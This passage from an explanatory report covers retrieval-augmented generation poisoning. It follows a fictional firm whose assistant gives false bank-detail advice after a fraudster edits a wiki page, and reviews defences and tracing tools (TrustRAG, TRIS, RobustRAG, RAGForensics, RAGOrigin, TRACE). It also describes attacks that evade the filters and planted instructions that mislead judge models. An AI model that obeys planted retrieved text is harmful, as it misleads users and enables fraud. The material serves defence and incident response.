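A low threshold removes genuine texts along with the planted ones, while a high threshold lets planted texts through. Norvale would have particular trouble with short chunks. Suppose the finance director rewrote the procedure in the handbook as "To change a supplier's bank details, phone the supplier on the number already on file." This would help the retriever find the procedure, but four of the sentence's 13 different words ("change", "supplier's", "bank" and "details") also appear in the clerk's question. Its density is therefore at least 4 ÷ 13, or about 0.31, so FilterRAG would remove the correct procedure at its standard setting.

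The experimental setup was also simpler than a working system. Each question came with two planted and two genuine texts, from which the filter selected two. The researchers tested only the PoisonedRAG attack and did not measure the overhead of running the small model on every retrieved text.

### Grouping the retrieved texts

Attackers who plant several texts for one question often produce them in the same way, so the texts' embeddings lie close together. *TrustRAG*, a 2025 defence by Zhou, Lee and colleagues that shares its name with the later paper on source scores, first divides the retrieved texts into two clusters. It removes a cluster if its embeddings are unusually close together and its texts share much of their wording. The language model then generates information about the question from its training alone, compares this with the remaining texts and selects which source to rely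 on.

Clustering does little against a single planted text because it has no near-copies. The table shows results for PoisonedRAG with one planted text per question, using Mistral Nemo 12B as the model. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Dataset | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages | Accuracy without retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 28%, 68% | 38%, 54% | 74%, 13% | 57% |
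| Natural Questions | 42%, 51% | 46%, 40% | 67%, 11% | 70% |
| MS-MARCO | 52%, 43% | 50%, 44% | 84%, 12% | 70% |

Most of the protection comes from the second stage, which relies on what the model learned in training. On Natural Questions, the model did slightly better with no documents than the defended system did under attack. The model learned nothing in training about Norvale's private rules, such as who must approve a change of bank details, so it has no knowledge against which to check a forged page.

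### Combining several checks

Checks that catch different texts may work better together than any one of them alone. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) places three checks between the retriever and the model. The first re-embeds the 50 retrieved texts with a second encoder, divides them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second looks for structural traces that PoisonedRAG leaves in its texts. In the third, a language model answers the question without documents, then removes texts that strongly contradict its answer unless they give evidence of a legitimate update.

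With five planted texts per question and only the first two layers running by default, TRIS gave these results:

| Dataset | Attack success rate without TRIS | With TRIS | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack with TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 76% |

In the exposure calculation, reducing the attack's success rate from 67% to 3% has about the same effect as reducing exposure from 91 days to four. Those success rates are for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. When Munir and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew its general design, the attack succeeded in 45% of cases on Natural Questions without a defence, 32% with two layers and 15% with all three. Reducing the success rate from 45% to 15% has only as much effect as reducing exposure from 91 days to 30.

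The third layer added roughly 16 to 19 seconds per question in that test, whereas the first two together took about 0.012 seconds. It also sometimes removed genuine passages, so the original attack succeeded 9% of the time against all three layers, compared with 3% against the first two alone.

The researchers also tried ten questions about events after the model's training. The third layer couldn't assess any of the documents, so it kept them all, which is better than deleting text it can't assess. It would probably have the same problem with Norvale's private procedures, leaving only the first two layers to filter them. Those layers removed all 30 planted texts in this small test, but an attacker who knew the design would have a success rate closer to 32% than to 15%.

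TRIS also removes many harmless texts. In the test with the informed attacker, the first two layers removed about 17 of the 50 texts for each question. Only about 2.5 of those were planted, so roughly a third of the genuine texts were lost. In a large collection, other texts may contain the same information, but Norvale's payment procedure is in a single chunk of the handbook. Clustering also needs enough texts to be effective. The attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time when the system retrieved only five texts, and Norvale's assistant retrieves three.

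Requiring two checks to agree before removing a text can reduce the number of genuine texts lost. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) removes a document at its first stage only if both a clustering filter and a filter based on meaning flag it. If two independent checks each flagged 5% of genuine texts and 90% of bad ones, requiring both flags would remove 0.25% of the genuine texts but only 81% of the bad ones. Real checks are rarely independent, so the actual trade-off could be better or worse.

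### Answering from each passage separately

These detectors have to recognise a bad text. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system designed instead to limit how much any one text can affect the final answer. The model answers from each passage, or each small group of passages, separately, and the system then combines the answers.

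For a question with a few possible answers, the system can count how many retrieved passages support each one. Suppose it retrieves five passages on whether a clerk must phone the supplier before changing bank details, and the correct answer is "yes". If one passage is forged, "yes" wins by four votes to one. It still wins by three to two if two are forged, so an attacker needs three forgeries to change the result. At that point, no way of combining the answers can identify the correct one without outside information, because most of the relevant evidence comes from the attacker.

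Counting votes also guarantees that the result won't change, however the forged passages are worded, if the leading answer among the genuine passages is ahead by more votes than the attacker has passages. For example, one forged passage can't overturn a lead of four votes to none. If two genuine passages support yes, one supports no and one contains no answer, the lead is only one vote. A single forgery could then force a tie, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

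Free-text answers are harder to count because "phone the supplier" and "call them first" mean the same thing. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and keeps the frequent ones. It counts each keyword once per answer, so a forged passage can add only one to a word's count, however often it repeats the word. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. For longer answers, a second version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token. This also limits each run's influence, since a probability can't exceed 1.

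On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. Xiang and colleagues could certify correct answers for 38% of the questions with RobustRAG and none with ordinary RAG. A certified answer stays correct whatever an attacker writes, provided the number of bad passages stays within an assumed limit, which in most of their experiments was one among ten. The 38% is therefore a guaranteed minimum under that limit. Against the attacks they tried, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

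Xu and colleagues describe ReliabilityRAG, which looks for a consistent majority among the retrieved documents, and RA-RAG, which gives credible sources more weight. When Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version of RobustRAG, its results depended heavily on one setting. With the best setting they tried, it did better than TRIS on HotpotQA, with an attack success rate of 3% and accuracy of 67%. But that test had only 30 questions, and another setting gave 5% accuracy in one run and 53% in another, a difference they could not explain. They also withdrew any claim that TRIS beats a well-configured TrustRAG against informed attackers.

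The table compares what the five defences need.

| Defence | What it inspects | Language models in the tests | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevPRAG | The model's activations | Five open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters | About 0.002 seconds, plus access to the model's internals |
| FilterRAG | Density of related words | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 | One small-model call per retrieved text |
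| TrustRAG | Clusters, then the model's own knowledge | Several, including Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B | Extra model calls in the second stage |
| TRIS | Clusters, text structure and contradictions | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a check on Llama 2 7B | About 0.012 seconds, or 16 to 19 seconds with the third layer always on |
| RobustRAG | Separate answers from groups of passages | Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 | 31 to 36 model calls in Munir and colleagues' version |

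These models, even those in the TRIS experiments, are old by 2026 standards. Xu and colleagues also warn against ranking defences by their headline results, because each study chooses its own attacks, limits and measurements. They found that few defences had been tested against an attacker who knew the defence being used.

### When the bad text looks normal

Detectors of abnormal text depend on poisoned documents differing measurably from genuine ones. Poisoned documents are harder to detect when they are fluent, plausible and suited to the collection, and tightening the threshold to catch them also removes more genuine documents. Voting avoids this problem but depends on poisoned documents being a minority.

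Norvale's neglected stores can violate both assumptions without an attacker. The 2019 procedure is ordinary business prose, and the training slides and the reply template contain copies of it. If the retriever returns all three copies and the handbook, the old procedure wins the vote three to one. TRIS's first layer might also keep the copies as the largest cluster and discard the handbook. TrustRAG's first stage could instead remove the copies because they are so similar. That would help here but would do harm if three stores held copies of a correct safety procedure.

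Most of the experiments use planted text, so they provide little evidence about such cases. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a small test closer to Norvale's problem. The test uses GPT-4o-mini as the language model and 100 questions for which Google had returned web pages that naturally contradict each other.

| Method | Correct answers |
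|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 48% |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 50% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 56% |
| TrustPropRAG, the paper's own method | 59% |

The best method answered only 11 more of the 100 questions correctly than ordinary RAG, and it still got 41 wrong. It answered three more correctly than ReliabilityRAG, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few questions. The pages came from the open web, where several independent sites may carry the right answer. Norvale's correct procedure appears only in the handbook, so a method that looks for agreement between documents would have less evidence for it.

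## Tracing a bad answer and removing its source

At 1:55 one Tuesday morning, the fraudster logs in through the contractor's forgotten account and edits the 2019 procedure on Norvale's wiki to say that the rule about phoning suppliers has lapsed and a supplier's email is enough. The connector copies the page at 2:00, and at 2:05 the fraudster restores the old wording. At 10:00 an accounts clerk asks the assistant how to change a supplier's bank details, follows its answer and enters an account number from a forged email. Three weeks later the real supplier phones to ask why it hasn't been paid.

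The clerk tells the security team that she followed the assistant's advice. The team has to recover the text the model received, work out which part of it produced the answer, find the document that part came from and who wrote it, and identify everyone else who got the same advice.

### Testing the retrieved chunks

If Norvale logged the version of every retrieved chunk, the team can rebuild Tuesday's context. It contained the altered wiki procedure, the contractor's comment from 2021 and the supplier FAQ. The team can then test a chunk by asking the question again without it and seeing whether the answer changes.

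Removing one chunk at a time could mislead the team here. Without the altered procedure, the model may still answer that an email is enough, because the contractor's comment makes almost the same claim. If the team removes only the comment, the model still has the altered procedure. Each chunk therefore looks harmless on its own, so the team has to test combinations. Three chunks have 2³ = 8 combinations, including the empty one. Testing each five times, to allow for variation in the model's answers, takes 40 runs. Ten chunks would have 1,024 combinations.

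The test also covers only the chunks in the context. If the context holds three chunks and a copy of the falsehood ranks fourth, deleting any of the three will move that copy into the context.

### RAGForensics

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a tool that searches further down the ranking. It needs the user's question, the wrong answer and access to the stored texts, but not to the internals of the retriever or the language model.

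The tool retrieves the k most similar chunks and asks a language model, separately for each one, whether the chunk is meant to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct. The tool sets aside every chunk for which the model answers yes, retrieves again from the rest, and stops once the model has answered no for k chunks.

The researchers tested the tool on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO with three attacks. For each combination of dataset and attack, they used 50 wrong answers, with five planted texts per question. The tool missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. When an attacker added a sentence claiming that the planted text would lead to the correct answer, the tool still classified at least 97.3% of texts correctly.

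Removing the flagged texts reduced the attacks' success rate to 0–12% of questions. But the systems answered only 40–84% of the questions correctly, so removing a falsehood does not guarantee a right answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore stored a correct text for each reported question and indexed it under the question's wording. They also put a marker around the text and instructed the model to trust marked text. Correct answers rose to 96–100%, as expected given that the researchers had added the answers to the store.

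Norvale could use the first half of this remedy. Its handbook refers to "payee master data", so indexing the procedure under the clerk's question would help the retriever find it. The marker is riskier because a fraudster who learned it could put it around a forged page.

### Scoring each text's responsibility

The same team, with two new members, later developed RAGOrigin, described in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). The method starts from the same question and wrong answer but also uses a small open language model to calculate probabilities.

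RAGOrigin first determines how many texts to examine. It sorts the store by similarity to the question and divides it into groups of k texts. The system's language model answers the question from each group alone, and another model checks whether the result matches the reported answer. The search stops when half of the groups tried have failed to reproduce the reported answer. At Norvale, with k = 3, the first group reproduces the wrong answer. If the second group, which includes the handbook, doesn't, the search stops there and the tool examines the six chunks in the two groups.

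It calculates three numbers for each chunk:

- the chunk's similarity to the question
- how well the small model predicts the words of the question after reading the chunk
- how well it predicts the words of the wrong answer after reading the chunk and the question

The two prediction scores are average log-probabilities per token. To put all three numbers on the same scale, the tool subtracts the average for the examined chunks and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a value z. The responsibility score is:

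score = (z_similarity + z_question + z_answer) ÷ 3

A clustering method then splits the scores into two groups, and the tool flags the group with the higher scores. The table uses invented values to show a run on a copy of Tuesday's index.

| Chunk | z_similarity | z_question | z_answer | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered wiki procedure | 1.45 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.24 | Yes |
| Contractor's comment | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Yes |
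| Supplier FAQ | 0.08 | −0.50 | −0.77 | −0.40 | No |
| Training slides with the old procedure | −0.27 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Finance handbook | −0.72 | −0.83 | −0.99 | −0.85 | No |
| Supplier holiday calendar | −1.52 | −1.50 | −1.21 | −1.41 | No |

The tool finds the training slides even though they ranked fourth and never reached the model. But it also puts a forgery, an honest mistake and an outdated copy in the same group, because all three support the wrong answer.

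Since the tool always makes two groups, it will normally flag some stored text even when none of it caused the error. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask the language model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to its training. This check recognised 97% of the errors that occurred without an attack. However, it would treat an error caused by Norvale's legitimate 2019 page as an attack. The model's training didn't cover Norvale's procedures, so it would be unlikely to repeat the old one without the page.

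In the main tests, which covered five datasets and nine attacks, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine texts and missed at most 1% of planted ones. Each trace took up to 2.2 seconds and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees, but the researchers used a machine with eight data-centre GPUs. On the Natural Questions dataset, ContextCite and AttriBoT, two general tools for measuring how much each text contributed to an answer, missed 24–52% of planted texts and wrongly flagged 24–47% of genuine ones.

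In the same experiments, RAGForensics was weak against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. It missed 54–87% of the planted texts on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. After the researchers removed the texts it had flagged, these attacks still succeeded 55–97% of the time across the five datasets. Zhang and colleagues explain that instructions in the planted texts misled the model judging them. A model that summarises logs carries the same risk.

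RAGOrigin also traced texts that cause harm only together. For example, one page could say that from 2027 an email will be enough, and another could tell the assistant to give only the 2027 rule. Neither page alone would make the assistant present the false rule as current. In a test of such pairs, the tool missed at most 2% of the planted texts. But the attackers had started each text with the target question to get it retrieved, which probably raised the text's similarity score and made it easier to trace.

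In another test, the researchers added ten relevant texts per question after the wrong answer, and accuracy barely changed, but the planted texts were still in the store. At Norvale, the altered procedure has been gone from the index since Wednesday morning, so either tool, run on today's index, would probably identify the restored 2019 page as the source of the bad answer.

### Tracing influential words

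The third method, TRACE, doesn't need a complaint. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, designed it to check the retrieved documents before the model answers. It measures the influence of each token as:

influence of token i = ‖∇_{x_i} log P(y | x)‖

Here x is the document's sequence of token embeddings, x_i is the embedding of token i, and y is the fixed phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The gradient ∇ measures how strongly a small change in x_i would affect the probability that the model writes y. Because TRACE computes this gradient, it needs access to the model's internals, as RevPRAG does.

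TRACE picks the five most influential tokens in each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps those that occur in several documents as candidates. In a second pass, it replaces the fixed phrase with each candidate and measures influence again. If a candidate's words are highly influential in several documents, TRACE raises an alarm and reports them as the likely false answer. At Norvale, the reported word might be "email".

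In tests of TRACE against PoisonedRAG, five planted texts filled all five retrieved places. At a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions, averaged over three models and three datasets. It identified at least part of the attacker's answer in about 81% of attacks. In a direct comparison at a more sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95–100% of attacks and RAGForensics detected 85–99%, depending on the model and dataset. TRACE took about 1 to 9 seconds per question, and RAGForensics took 5 to 17.

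These results depend on several documents repeating the same answer. When only one of the five retrieved documents was planted, detection at the balanced setting fell to 10%. A looser setting raised detection to 68%, but TRACE identified the attacker's answer in less than 8% of cases. TRACE would therefore often miss fraudsters who plant a single page.

TRACE can also raise false alarms when genuine passages agree. In 17 sets of documents where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, it did so 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues say that TRACE can't distinguish malicious agreement from genuine agreement, and they recommend it only as a first screen.

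| | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a reported wrong answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Needs the answering model's internals | No | No | Yes |
| What it identifies | Individual texts | Individual texts | A suspicious set of documents and a likely false answer |
| Several texts with the same falsehood | Works, except against some refusal attacks | Works | Works best in this case |
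| Separates malice from an honest mistake | No | No | No |

All three methods test for influence on an answer, and a sincere author can influence an answer as much as a fraudster can. Norvale needs evidence from outside the text to judge intent.

Someone also has to confirm that the reported answer is wrong. The fraudster could complain that the assistant was wrong to tell him to phone a supplier, and a tracing tool would then flag the handbook. If the system deleted flagged texts automatically, he could remove the correct procedure without editing the handbook. The RAGOrigin paper acknowledges this danger and recommends that a person check the result. At Norvale, that person should work in finance.

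### From the chunk to the author and other answers

The log links the altered chunk to a wiki page and version. The wiki's edit history shows that the contractor's account changed the page at 1:55 and changed it back at 2:05. This timing is much better evidence of intent than the wording, because an honest author would have little reason to correct a page just before the connector ran and undo the correction just after.

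The history shows which account made the edit but not who was using it. The contractor left in 2021 and may not know that someone has his password. The team can compare the wiki's login records with his usual locations, disable the account and list every other page it has edited since he left.

The team also has to search the log for every answer whose context included the altered version. At the rates from the exposure calculation, 18 of that day's 20 questions about payments would have retrieved it, and about 14 answers would have repeated its claim. Someone should read all 18 answers, because an answer can repeat a false procedure in different words. The team can then check the payment system to see which of the employees who received those answers later changed a supplier's bank details.

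### Removing every copy

The fraudster has already removed his version from the wiki, but the old procedure, the contractor's comment and copies of both can still mislead the next clerk. Deleting the source page removes the text from only one of the places where it may be stored.

| Place | Why the text may survive | What Norvale can do |
|---|---|---|
| Index | The connector hasn't run, or doesn't detect deletions | Delete the page's chunks directly, then search the index for their wording |
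| Other silos | The slides and the reply template have no link to the wiki | Search every store for similar passages and ask each owner to correct them |
| Cached answers | Some systems reuse a saved answer without searching again | Delete cached answers based on the chunk, or clear the whole cache |
| Assistant's memory | A saved note may not name the page it came from | Check the notes saved since the page entered the index |
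| Backups | Restoring a backup brings the text back | Keep a list of removed texts and delete them again after any restore |
| Staff documents | Employees may have pasted the answer elsewhere | Ask the people who received it |

In RoyChowdhury and colleagues' test, deletions took effect in Copilot within minutes, but Norvale's nightly connector is much slower. Norvale can measure the delay for each store by adding a harmless page that contains an invented word and waiting until the assistant can find the page. It can then delete the page and keep asking about the word until the assistant no longer finds it. This test would also reveal a connector that never processes deletions.

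A hurried deletion can destroy evidence, so Norvale should first block retrieval from the whole procurement wiki with a filter applied at every search, which takes effect at once. It should also make the assistant refer payment questions to finance. The team should stop the wiki's connector too, since its next run could recreate the chunks under new identifiers that the filter doesn't recognise.

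Next, the team should save read-only copies of the index, the logs, the edit history, the cache and the assistant's memory, and suspend any automatic deletion of logs. It should then contact the bank and the 18 employees, because another payment could go out while the team cleans up the stores. It should purge the bad copies in the stores only after taking these steps.

Deleting the chunks is usually enough for a few known pages. Rolling the index back to the Monday before the attack would undo three weeks of legitimate changes, or about 7,500 chunks at 500 per working day. It would also restore documents Norvale has since deleted and old versions of access lists it has corrected, so a former member of the finance team might regain access to the team's folder. And it wouldn't remove the 2019 page, which was already in the index that Monday.

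Rebuilding the index from the current stores avoids these problems but copies any falsehoods the stores still contain. It makes most sense if an intruder wrote directly to the index, because the team then can't be sure which chunks to trust. A rollback is useful when the stores themselves are damaged and the last good snapshot is recent.

Before lifting the block, the team should ask the clerk's original question, the other 17 affected questions and several rewordings, including some that name the supplier. It should check the retrieved chunks as well as the answers, because a model may answer correctly with the bad text still in its context. Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluations of systems with memory also test whether planted content affects a later session. Norvale should therefore repeat the questions in new conversations. It should then send the correct procedure to everyone who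 received the false one.

### The same incident without logs

Suppose Norvale had kept no record of questions, retrieved chunks or answers, and no old copies of its index. When the team asks the clerk's question again, the assistant says to copy the account number from the supplier's email and links to the 2019 page. RAGForensics or RAGOrigin would probably flag the same page. The evidence seems to fit, so the team concludes that the clerk followed an outdated procedure.

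It deletes the page and closes the case, but the contractor's account still works. The fraudster can edit another page the following week.

A careful investigator might still find the ten-minute change in the wiki's edit history. That would show that someone altered the page around the time the connector ran, but not that the connector copied the altered version or that the clerk's answer came from it.

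| Question | With versioned logs | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| What did the assistant tell the clerk? | The log has the full answer | Norvale has only her memory of it |
| Which texts did the model receive? | The altered procedure, the contractor's comment and the FAQ | Unknown, because the index has changed since |
| Did the forgery cause the answer? | It was in the context and can produce the answer alone, but so can the comment | Norvale can't tell the forgery's effect from that of the old page |
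| How long was the forgery in the index? | From 2:00 on Tuesday to 2:00 on Wednesday | About a day at most, if the connector ran on time and the edit history is complete |
| Who else received the false advice? | The users behind the 18 answers | Unknown |
| Did the repair work? | The team can repeat the affected questions | The team can test only the questions it thinks of |

Even with complete logs, Norvale cannot fully settle the third question, because either of two texts in the context could have produced the answer. It can still prove that the altered text reached the model, which is enough to justify disabling the account and looking for the fraudster's other edits.

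Without logs, Norvale can still limit its losses by calling every supplier whose bank details have changed, using phone numbers it had on file before the change. If there were 60 changes in the three weeks and each call took ten minutes, this would take ten hours. But the team wouldn't know that the forgery had been in the index for only one day, or whether there had been an earlier one. To be safe, it would have to check every change since an administrator connected the wiki to the assistant.
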